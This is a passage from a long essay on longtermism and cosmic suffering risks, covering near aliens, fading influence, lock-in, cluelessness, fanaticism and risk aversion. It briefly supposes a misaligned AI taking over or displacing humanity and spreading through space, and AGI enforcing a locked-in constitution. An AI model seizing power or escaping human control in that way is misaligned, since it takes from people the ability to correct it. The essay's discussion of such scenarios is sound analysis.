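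Since May 2026 the Pentagon has also been publishing its UFO files in batches. *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the eighth came out on 20 November. *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files* (Brown, 2026) explains that the government calls a case unresolved when it can't say definitively what people saw, often because the data are too poor. To identify an object, investigators want original footage, the exact time and place, details of the camera and preferably a second sensor. Brown adds that AARO's director testified to the Senate that the office had not verified any sign of aliens or their technology. The released videos may not settle much. *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos* (Hanks, 2026) reports that an analysis of 112 of them exposed a new problem in judging whether they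 show anomalous capabilities.

We know that people keep filing reports that nobody can explain, and we would expect this whether or not aliens were here. If we treat such reports as certain either way, our only other evidence is that aliens are not clearly visible, which has a 40% chance if they are here. With Vinding's prior, the probability of near aliens is then

(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.004,

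or 0.4%. This seems a better use of Vinding's numbers than the 17%, which assumes that at least some of the disputed sightings are what they appear to be.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

One critic compares Vinding's reasoning to Pascal's mugging, because anyone can make a subject look enormously important by suggesting that aliens may be behind it. Vinding replies that the argument starts from evidence, namely reports puzzling enough to deserve a closer look. Vinding also thinks that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of aliens nearby would be worth exploring, though it wouldn't necessarily deserve much weight in our decisions.

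A 0.4% chance that nearby aliens control the far future lowers the expected value of cosmic work by only 0.4%, because their control would reduce how much depends on our choices. The case for shifting towards the near term is therefore unlike a Pascal's mugging, in which a vast stake makes up for a tiny probability. A proposal to influence the aliens themselves is closer to one, because it does multiply a small probability by an enormous stake.

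### What a ruling power would change

Distant civilizations make our expansion less important, but if we do expand, it matters just as much whether the result is good or bad. A power that already rules our region would make both matter less, because it would probably not let our descendants expand far enough to rival it. A misaligned AI built here could not take over the galaxy, and humans could not cause a cosmic disaster that such a power was able to prevent. Human extinction would also matter less for the far future. The hypothesis is testable in principle, since our descendants filling the galaxy without interference would be evidence against it.

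The estimates are too low to change priorities much. Even a 17% chance of nearby aliens who leave us no cosmic influence would lower p, the probability that we have such influence, only from 0.5 to about 0.42. Cosmic work that was 500,000 times as good as local work before this adjustment would still be about 416,000 times as good. Local work would overtake cosmic work only if cosmic work had been better by 20% or less. A funder that spends a share p of its budget on the cosmic future would move about 8% of the budget to local work, or 0.2% if the chance of nearby aliens is 0.4%.

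If a more advanced power already controls our region, which local work matters most depends partly on when that power steps in. Vinding suggests that it might have to halt a younger civilization that approaches the physical limits of technology. At current growth rates, humans could reach those limits in computing within about 250 years. Halting us then would rule out the largest local s-risks, such as a solar system full of suffering digital minds.

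It might not prevent 10^15 such minds on Earth, though. If each needs 10^17 operations per second, as in Bostrom's estimate for a human brain, together they need 10^32, which is one ten-billionth of the computing power he thinks advanced technology could draw from a single star. A power that waited until we were close to the limit would act too late to prevent their creation, while a more cautious one might act much sooner. Neither is likely to prevent a future doubling of factory farming, which needs little new technology.

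How the power stops us also matters. If it only froze our technology, people might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years with whatever farms and laws they had when it did so. Permanently ending a moral catastrophe would then do far more good than the same reform in a society that would soon change anyway. If the power destroyed us, only the suffering we had already prevented would count.

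### Influencing the rulers

If aliens already control our region, we might affect the far future most through what they learn by watching us. They would probably see through any attempt to impress them, but Vinding points out that they would still learn something from it about how beings in our position behave.

If the aliens controlling our region had many other civilizations to learn from, our influence on them would be small. If they had studied a thousand and gave each equal weight, ours would supply a thousandth of their evidence, and most of what we do would barely change that thousandth. Even that could matter given their cosmic reach, but wagering on futures that aliens control favors opposite actions to wagering on futures that humans control.

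*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers a much broader class of greater powers, which need not control our region. This "cosmic host" might consist of distant civilizations, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks that such a host probably exists, though he doubts that the observable universe is likely to contain other civilizations. He argues that we have moral and practical reasons to respect any norms the host has, and to build superintelligent AI that is modest and cooperative.

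Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence and may object to delays that make us less likely to ever build it. The rulers Vinding describes would want to stop us before our technology could compete with theirs. So a pause in AI development might please one power and displease the other, and we have no evidence about which kind, if either, is watching.

Vinding proposes looking for such evidence by theorising about why aliens would stay hidden, searching existing reports for patterns, and pointing better sensors at places where people often report UFOs. Some of the sensor work is going ahead for security reasons. AARO began several projects in fiscal 2025 to develop sensors and software that can detect, track and identify unusual objects.

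## How long present-day actions keep their effects, and whether these can be foreseen

Even if we are alone in the universe and nobody is simulating us, we may have little influence over the far future. Later generations may undo our changes, or might have made the same changes anyway. And even if some effects last, we may not be able to tell beforehand whether they will be good.

### A model of fading influence

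In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out how quickly effects must fade for near-term work to do more expected good than far-future work. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Global health programmes, the benchmark, would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing existential catastrophes would make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilization exists in the year 3022, and Tarsney counts only the benefits after that date.

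Two kinds of event can end those benefits. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilization we saved. Or, if we had died out, another civilization might have replaced us, by evolving on Earth or arriving from elsewhere. After either event, it no longer matters whether we survived until 3022. So a difference lasts only if the state we bring about is stable and the state we avoided would have been too.

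With y for the number of years after 3022, the expected value of the research is

q × ∫ (a + b × n(y)) × e^(−r × y) dy,

where the integral runs from 3022 until the last stars burn out, in about 10^14 years.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Increase in the chance of surviving to 3022 | 2 × 10^-14 |
| a | Value of civilization on Earth per year | 6 billion years of healthy life |
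| b | Value per settled star per year | 300 million years of healthy life |
| n(y) | Stars settled by year y | Settlers leave in 3022 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light |
| r | Cancelling events per year | Left open |

The last factor, e^(−r × y), is the chance that no cancelling event has happened by year y. If r is 1 in 10,000, this chance is 90% after 1,000 years and 37% after 10,000. Tarsney leaves r open because it matters most and is the hardest to estimate. r is probably below 1 in 100, and could be too small to matter over the lifetime of the stars.

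The next table shows the value of the research as a multiple of the benchmark. The last column comes from a simpler version of the model, in which humanity never leaves Earth and the planet stays habitable for 500 million years.

| Average time between cancelling events | We settle space | We stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
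| 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If we settle space, near-term work comes first when r, the rate of events that would cancel the effects of present actions, is above about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. If we stay on Earth, it comes first when r is above about 0.000000012 per year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney thinks the true rate could plausibly be on either side of the first threshold, but that it would be very hard for it to be below the second. The yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed the second threshold.

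The value in the middle column rises so steeply because the number of stars settlers hold grows with the cube of time while they are still filling the Milky Way. If the effect lasts twice as long, they end up with eight times as many stars and have twice as long to use them, so the total value rises about sixteenfold.

Tarsney deliberately chose a low value for q, assuming that if everyone alive spent a thousand years working only on humanity's survival, they would raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour. Another estimate that Tarsney cites implies a q of at least 10^-7, five million times higher. At that value, the research would beat the benchmark even if we never left Earth and a cancelling event happened every 20 years. So the Earth-only result depends as much on how much safety a donor can buy as on how long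 that safety lasts.

Uncertainty about r also strengthens the case for far-future work, because a small chance that effects last can account for most of the average. Even someone who thinks space settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance, with a further 1 in 1,000 chance that cancelling events happen as rarely as once in a million years, should value the research at about 47 times the benchmark. A donor can put near-term work first on these grounds only if they are almost certain that effects fade, or refuse to act on such small chances.

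Fading is a bigger problem for work on cosmic s-risks than for preventing extinction, because much s-risk work tries to change values, institutions or the design of AI. Tarsney notes that people can undo such changes fairly easily, or make them later if we fail. Suppose events that would cancel the effects of a reform happen every 1,000 years, and those that would cancel the effects of work on survival happen every million years. With the same q and the same value per star, the work on survival is more than 100 billion times as valuable as the reform. Other civilizations make s-risk work more valuable relative to preventing extinction, since they make our survival less important but not the quality of our future.

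A civilization that survives for a long time could also drift between good and bad periods, in which case saving it might have an expected value close to zero. Tarsney doubts the good and the bad would balance so exactly. But on a strict suffering-focused view, the good periods can't make up for the bad ones, so saving such a civilization would make things worse.

### When other risks remain

Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Toby Ord to argue that pessimism about extinction weakens the case for preventing it. *High risk, low reward* assumes that each century humanity survives is worth v and that every century carries the same extinction risk, h. The expected value of the future, including this century, is then v(1 − h)/h.

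Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × h. If we survive, we gain v for this century and v(1 − h)/h for the later ones, which together come to v/h. The expected gain is therefore

f × h × v/h = f × v.

The risk cancels out, and even eliminating it for this century is worth only one extra century.

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are better than this one, but the increase is much smaller when the risk per century is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2%.

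Thorstad also applies this reasoning to biosecurity. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% per century, each year of life saved costs about 12.5 cents. But people saved from a pandemic could still die in another catastrophe. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50. If the money also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Under that same assumption, a total risk of 1% per century, half of it biological, would bring the cost down to $50. The case for biosecurity therefore depends heavily on the size of non-biological risks.

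The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will soon end. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts for 50 centuries. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20% chance of dying each day, who should do all they can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but might do better to enjoy the time they have if it lasts a year, since they will almost certainly die anyway.

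Thorstad finds little reason to expect a short period of danger followed by lasting safety. Thorstad sees limited gains from humanity becoming wiser by acting more as a single group, as some people hope it will. Several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's population, so if they came to care about everyone, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to them. Thorstad also doubts that richer societies will become safe by spending more on safety, as they may on the environment, because most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

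Background risk also lowers the expected amount of suffering in space, because our descendants have to survive long enough to cause it. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty. It has a 76% chance of reaching 2150, so the risk reduces the expected toll of a local catastrophe around that date by much less. But this assumes, as Thorstad's model does, that every existential catastrophe is an extinction that ends civilization. If the main danger is that AI displaces us and then spreads through space, a high risk to humanity does not make cosmic suffering less likely.

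### Can anything besides survival be made permanent?

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that extinction is not the only outcome with permanent effects, and that this century is at least as likely to bring "lock-in". Lock-in means that civilization enters a state, or starts moving towards one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. If only extinction has permanent effects, people who want to prevent cosmic suffering can make a lasting difference only by influencing whether civilization survives.

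This could happen, for example, if a government gave the job of enforcing a constitution to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work humans can. The system could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals hadn't changed. Human institutions can't preserve their aims this way, because each generation has to pass them on to the next.

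Space settlement could also make the effects of present-day actions last. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attackers wanted. If this makes star systems easy to defend, the first groups to settle them could hold them and keep their own values and laws in place indefinitely.

Short-lived events could then have permanent effects. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI within those twenty. The paper also describes a case in which preventing extinction would be a mistake. In this case, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse at every later time, so the loss would outweigh the gain.

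Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts that we can predictably bring about lasting changes. The effects of most actions fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. Immortal rulers would remove one common way for dictatorships to end, the ruler's death, but new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AGI would produce many new technologies very quickly. Hutchinson still gives risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, partly because a world with superintelligent AI may be so different that our intuitions about what lasts are unreliable.

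MacAskill replied that permanent extinction is the less likely event. If AI took power from humans, it would almost certainly still spread through space, and if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve. He therefore sees a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 that prevents life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. He puts the chance that some event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilization above 50%, though lower if we count only events whose effects we can predict.

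These figures alone don't show that lock-in deserves more effort. If they are 1% for extinction and 50% for lock-in, the two matter equally when the average lock-in changes the future's value by 2% as much as extinction would. We would also need to know how easily we can change each one. MacAskill's estimate for extinction depends on another species replacing us, which Mogensen doubts.

Another commenter, Ben Millwood, points out that preventing extinction only delays it unless later risk stays very low. People who expect lasting safety usually think that settling space will provide it, because no single disaster could reach every settlement. But that separation could protect ideas and social structures as well as people. Humanity could survive while its institutions keep changing, but this reason to expect lasting survival is also some reason to expect institutions to last.

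An action may only hasten a permanent change that would have happened anyway. Vasco Grilo, also replying to Hutchinson, imagines that the European Union bans battery cages for hens and never repeals the ban. Someone who campaigned for it may only have brought it forward by three to ten years, because others would have won it later. This is the second kind of cancelling event in Tarsney's model. If the ban covers 100 million hens and comes five years sooner, the campaign still spares them a total of 500 million years in cages. That is a large benefit for local work, but far smaller than the benefit of a change that lasts for millions of years across many stars.

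Failed attempts to change the distant future are good evidence about ordinary laws and movements, but weaker evidence about rules that machines would enforce, since nobody has tried to enforce rules that way. People who work on cosmic s-risks therefore have a reason to concentrate on decisions that AGI or space settlement might soon make hard to reverse. We should expect most other reforms to fade, so the case for them rests mainly on what they do for people and animals in the meantime.

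### How far ahead can we see?

Tarsney thinks we lack knowledge more than power. Someone who knew the chances of every possible outcome could write a book of instructions for steering civilization, and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade the right people to follow it. We might have equally powerful options but be unable to recognise them.

The evidence on forecasting is discouraging but thin. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. We therefore have little idea how well anyone can predict the effects that a law passed today will have in 2150, let alone in a million years.

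Efforts to prevent local s-risks decades away can fail because their effects fade or because we can't foresee those effects well. Suppose we pass a law to protect artificial minds from a catastrophe in 2150. If the chance of repeal or some other cancelling event is about 0.1% a year, the law has an 88% chance of still making a difference by then. At 1% a year the chance is 29%, and at 5% it is 0.2%. Many reforms would not last even until 2150, though that is much easier than lasting a million years.

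The law might also backfire, perhaps by driving the creation of such minds to places with no protections. Suppose the catastrophe has an expected toll of 10^12 victims and the law still has a 29% chance of mattering. If it matters, it has a 60% chance of preventing the whole toll and a 40% chance of doubling it. In expectation, the law spares 58 billion victims, more than a campaign would spare by rescuing all ten billion victims of some present wrong. But if we know only that the law's chance of helping is between 40% and 60%, its expected effect could be anywhere from 58 billion more victims to 58 billion fewer.

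### Cluelessness

This is an example of cluelessness, the inability to say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. Holding a door open for a stranger might change whom they meet and so which people are eventually born, but we have no more reason to expect good effects from holding the door than from letting it close, so we can reasonably let these possibilities cancel out. Complex cluelessness arises when we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving lives in a poor country could strengthen its economy and institutions, but it could also lead people to eat more factory-farmed meat.

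Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the orthodox approach, which is to estimate every long-term effect as best we can, add up the results and choose the option with the highest expected value. Greaves thinks this may be right but that alternatives are worth exploring, while Mogensen calls it naive. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues for a similar approach, in which we use our best judgement even when we are immensely uncertain.

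In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen shows that if we don't settle on a single estimate of an action's effects, a permissive principle can allow us to forgo a certain near-term benefit. The principle, called the maximality rule, excludes an option only if some other option does better on every reasonable estimate. Suppose a campaign will certainly prevent one unit of suffering this year, while reasonable estimates of its later effects run from 1,000 units prevented to 1,000 units caused. Its total effect then ranges from 1,001 units prevented to 999 caused. Doing nothing is better on some of these estimates, so the rule permits it.

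Local projects face this problem too, as Clifton suspected of animal welfare work. Researchers can count the hens that leave cages, but they can't measure a campaign's total effects. If the unknown later effects cancel out, as in the example of the door, the direct benefit determines whether the campaign does good overall. Otherwise, the direct benefit may be tiny compared with those effects. A donor who worries about cluelessness only when considering far-future work is applying the doubt selectively.

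### Vinding's reply

Vinding is not convinced that we are completely clueless. *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* (Vinding, 2022) compares our situation to chess, where nobody can foresee how a game will end, but players still know that some strategies are better than others. Similarly, we may have good reason to make society more willing to cooperate and compromise even if we don't know which conflict this will prevent. Vinding also warns that too much hesitation has downsides.

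One weakness of the chess analogy is that players learn good strategy from millions of finished games, but nobody has watched a civilization develop over a million years. We have much more experience of how cooperation works over decades, so the analogy better supports strategies against local catastrophes than strategies for the cosmic future.

In more recent essays, Vinding asks what we should do if we are clueless about the long term. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and the essay before it suggest giving some weight to more than one moral view. Suppose someone has 95% credence in a view on which all consequences count, and 5% in one on which only consequences we can realistically assess count. If the first view offers no guidance, they can act on the second, because the first gives no reason against it.

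Vinding supports the narrower view partly by appealing to the principle that "ought implies can". If we can't deliberately influence the very distant future, it is hard to see how we could have a duty to do so. We also seem right to help someone in agony in front of us even when we can't foresee the long-run results.

This reply works best if the broader view gives no reason at all to prefer either option. If someone who holds that view leans even slightly towards one option, and the stakes are cosmic, a 95% weight on it could easily outweigh a 5% weight on the other view. So the proposal helps people who are clueless about the far future more than people who are merely very uncertain about it.

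The proposal also leaves open which local problem to work on. Vinding gives two illustrative models that discount later consequences. In one, the population grows steadily on average, and 99% of the value we can influence falls within the next 700 years. In the other, growth is cubic, as it might be with space settlement, and nearly all of this value falls within 10,000 years. A catastrophe in 2150 would fall within both periods, and the longer one leaves time to settle nearby stars. A donor who counts only effects we can already measure would instead concentrate on present suffering.

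Vinding also suggests asking what a compassionate person would do. A general who could stop soldiers from torturing prisoners should stop them, even with no idea how this would affect the next million years. Compassion can also favour effectiveness. Vinding thinks it is more virtuous to save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive than to save ten. This gives us a reason to end the suffering we can see, even if we can't predict the far future. It is less clear how much a virtuous person would give up for artificial minds that may never exist, since both foresight and care for those already suffering seem to be virtues.

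## Whether a small chance of cosmic influence should still decide

The doubts about our cosmic influence make it less likely but don't rule it out. Someone could accept them all and still act as if we have that influence, because our choices matter far more if we do. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Michael Vassar making this point with the example of a patient who thinks he is Napoleon.

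Suppose $1 million can either spare 10,000 beings from severe suffering now or pay for research that helps only if we have cosmic influence, and we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that we do. If we have no cosmic influence, choosing the research means that 10,000 beings go without help. If we do, the research has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe with 10^20 victims, so it spares 10^11 victims in expectation. Multiplying by the 1 in 1,000 chance that we have cosmic influence still leaves 100 million, which is 10,000 times the sure benefit.

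Expected value therefore supports wagering on the research here, but only while the probability of influence is above 1 in 10 million. This donor also gives up relief for 10,000 beings, whereas a patient who acts like Napoleon gives up very little.

### Wagers on other futures

The first of Vinding's two answers to the wager is that a small group of altruists may have no more influence over humanity's descendants than over near aliens. In the example, the one in a billion chance of success already allows for how little control a small group has. A donor who imagined humanity acting as one would choose a much higher figure, so the answer helps guard against inflated estimates, but it doesn't reduce the stakes.

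The second answer is that someone who bets on long shots with vast stakes might do better to bet on influencing nearby aliens than on humanity's future. If such aliens exist, they already have cosmic reach, while humans are far from having it and may never get there. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that aliens control our region and a 0.1% chance that humans will control a cosmic future. If we could influence both equally well, the bet on aliens would be four times as good. Vinding does not endorse this argument but thinks it deserves consideration, especially if we include any aliens who might one day learn about us.

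Neither answer favours local work, because both are reasons to pursue another cosmic target. The opposed wager would help local work only if it supported the opposite of the first wager's action and the two cancelled out. In the example, they would have to cancel almost exactly, because if even 0.01% of the 100 million were left over, the research would still match the sure benefit.

### The price of ignoring tiny chances

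A donor could refuse to let such a small chance decide. This means rejecting fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any chance of success, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states a version for disasters, in which for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

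Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Maximising expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson agrees that this is counterintuitive, but thinks the alternatives to accepting it are worse.

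*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to avoid letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then keeps offering further swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

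If each ticket is better than the one before, the last should be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting this conclusion "recklessness", and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. We can avoid it by being "timid", which means turning down one of the swaps however much the prize grows, or by denying that a series of improvements has to end in something better than its starting point.

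One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. But the value of helping someone then depends on how close the universe already is to the limit. Our priorities today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, or in galaxies we can never reach. Timid theories can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. So it may be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

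Wilkinson adds a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism. They must accept either that multiplying every value in a choice by the same number can change which option is better, or that a tiny difference in probability can matter more than any difference in value.

The paradox also arises if we replace the happy years with years of agony. A timid theory must then sometimes allow us to refuse to make a possible torment vastly shorter, because doing so would also make it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible. They doubt that there is any limit to how bad things can get, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there have been many already. The people who worry most about s-risks therefore have the hardest time defending a limit on value.

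Fanaticism has serious problems. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value, although they are almost certain that none exists. The reasoning that puts cosmic s-risks ahead of local ones can likewise lead a donor to neglect both, even a catastrophe with 10^20 victims, for the faintest chance of preventing infinite suffering. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops a new method for comparing infinite options, but the method is also fanatical. The paper points out that similar problems arise with large finite numbers, so the solution may not lie in a better theory of infinity.

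Our intuitions about small chances aren't very reliable. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. But people who are wrong to ignore a 1% chance might still be right to ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we live only once, so we never place enough bets for the wins to make up for the losses. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the bets of countless people, which do average out. This is a good reply for independent bets, such as a hundred vaccine projects that each have a 1% chance of success, but a much weaker one for bets on humanity's cosmic influence, which all fail together if we lack that influence.

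Schwitzgebel's blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to the devil's offers by treating decision theory as a tool that we can put aside when it leads to paradox. On this view a donor need not accept the wager, but has no test for when the numbers have become too large to trust. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we cannot satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions in full generality. A donor who sets aside a small chance of cosmic influence is not obviously irrational, but has no well-behaved general rule to justify the choice.

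### Risk aversion and extinction

Risk aversion departs less from expected value than ignoring small chances does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who can visit one reserve and see 49 new species for certain, or visit another with an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers 50 species in expectation, but choosing the first seems quite rational.

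The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for such preferences. It replaces the probability x of doing at least a certain amount of good with a number R(x). For a risk-averse person, R(x) is smaller than x, so good outcomes get less weight than their probabilities and bad outcomes get more. If R(x) = x^1.5, for instance, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, and an even chance of saving 100 species is worth only as much as saving about 35 for certain.

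Pettigrew applies this theory to four possible futures. The table shows each future's value in years of blissful life and its contribution to the total with and without risk aversion.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution to expected value | Contribution if R(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | 10^13 | 10^10 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | nearly all the rest | about 10^13 | about 10^13 |
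| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | −10^10 | −1.5 × 10^10 |

Suppose a gift to a charity that tries to secure a long happy future makes that future more likely by 3 in 10 billion. Because humanity might survive without flourishing, the gift also makes the long miserable future more likely by 1 in 10 billion. A donor who maximises expected value would make the gift. The risk-averse donor weights the first change at 0.15% of its size and the second at 150%, so by that weighting the gift does more harm than good. On Pettigrew's numbers, this donor should instead support a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity.

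Pettigrew suggests this may hold even for donors who like taking risks. Suppose eight roped climbers are below a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back, and the leader has to decide without consulting them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when we might harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Many of the people affected by humanity's future are presumably cautious.

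Pettigrew hopes the argument is wrong but is not satisfied with any of the replies in the paper. One reply is that art and science add value to a good future, while nothing comparable makes a bad future worse. Another is that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself. Pettigrew answers that we value such beings for what they can do, such as caring for each other, and that they don't do these things in the miserable future.

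A third reply is that Buchak's theory is irrational. Suppose the birdwatcher makes two trips, and on each she chooses between seeing 49 species for certain and taking a gamble. The second gamble pays off exactly when the first does not. If she chooses the certain option both times, she sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew responds that if she knows about both choices in advance, the theory tells her to take both gambles.

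The assumed effects of the gifts raise a more basic problem. The gift to the extinction charity raises the chance of extinction by only 6 in 10 billion, yet it cuts the chance of the long miserable future by a fifth, from 10 in 10 billion to 8. If the added chance of extinction instead came from the other futures in proportion to their probabilities, nearly all of it would come from the mediocre-or-better future, and the same risk-averse donor would want humanity to survive.

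Even if the extinction charity has the assumed effects, extinction is not the best option. If other work makes the long miserable future less likely by the same amount and the mediocre-or-better one more likely, that work is better whatever our attitude to risk, because it prevents as much misery without sacrificing any good futures. Attempts to end humanity could also leave survivors in a much worse world, and would turn nearly everyone against the people trying to reduce suffering.

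Risk aversion about how the world turns out strengthens the case for preventing cosmic s-risks. Cutting the chance of the long miserable future by one in a million billion is worth 10,000 years of life in expectation, and the risk-averse donor would value it at 15,000. Pettigrew's comparable gift to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children who would each live another 70 years, so it is worth 630 years in expectation.

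Buchak reached a different result in a 2019 lecture. On her account, averting extinction should come before improving people's health today, which should come before making a wonderful long-term future more likely. Her account gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so its recommendations depend heavily on whether we count extinction or lasting misery as the worst.

The ranking reverses if donors are risk-averse about the difference they make themselves. A one in a million billion chance of preventing the long miserable future is then worth only 0.0003 years of life, while the malaria gift is worth about 600. But these donors are still reckless, as Beckstead and Thomas show for this kind of theory when value has no limit. If the stakes rise above about 2 × 10^25 years of life, the small chance is again worth more than the malaria gift. It also seems odd to care so much about whether our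 own gift helped, since this makes no difference to those who suffer.

### Dividing money among worldviews

*A Case Against Strong Longtermism* shows that a project has to achieve very little if we decide by expected value. With 10^24 expected future people, spending $100 to lower existential risk by 2.5 × 10^-26 does as much good as giving it to the best health charities. The essay instead recommends "worldview diversification", which means splitting a budget across worldviews.

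Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes "sequence thinking" from "cluster thinking". In sequence thinking, we multiply our best guesses in a single model and accept the answer. In cluster thinking, we look at a decision from several perspectives and don't let any one of them dominate. Suppose a funder can pay legal scholars to draft a model treaty on space settlement, or provide preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria. A funder who uses sequence thinking may choose the treaty because the future is so large, even if governments will probably ignore it. One who uses cluster thinking would also consider the evidence for each project and the record of the people running it, and might choose the medicine.

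One missing or badly estimated factor can change a single model's result by many orders of magnitude. The essay accepts that we could allow for this by choosing more cautious probabilities, but it is hard to know how cautious to be.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and is 60% confident in a worldview on which small chances of cosmic influence count in full, and 40% confident in one on which they don't. After further thought, it reverses these figures. The table shows how much it spends on the cosmic future under three rules.

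| Rule | At 60% confidence | At 40% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value across worldviews | $100 million | $100 million |
| Divide the money in proportion to confidence | $60 million | $40 million |
| Follow the most likely worldview | $100 million | nothing |

Under the first rule, the cosmic worldview dominates because much more is at stake if it is true. Beckstead and Thomas show that if we treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility, even a tiny credence in a reckless theory makes our preferences reckless. The third rule, which the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend, avoids this, but a small change in confidence around 50% can move the whole budget from one worldview to another.

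Dividing the money allows the portfolio to respond gradually even when the ranking by expected value stays the same. But if the cosmic worldview is right, it sacrifices a lot of expected good. In the opening example, a dollar spent on cosmic work does 10,000 times as much expected good as a dollar spent on present suffering, so moving $20 million to present suffering loses almost all the expected good that money would have done. The division can also depend arbitrarily on how the funder counts worldviews. A funder that gives equal shares to a cosmic worldview and a near-term one spends half its money on near-term work. If it splits the near-term worldview into one for humans and one for animals, that share rises to two-thirds.

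### Present suffering or local s-risks?

Rules that weaken the case for cosmic work can also weaken the case for work on local s-risks. The donor with $1 million from the earlier example could also fund work on a local s-risk that has a 0.1% chance of producing 10^15 victims. If the money reduces this risk by one part in 100,000, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. The cosmic research has a 1 in 1 trillion chance of making a difference, while relief of present suffering is certain. The next table shows how many victims each option is worth under different rules.

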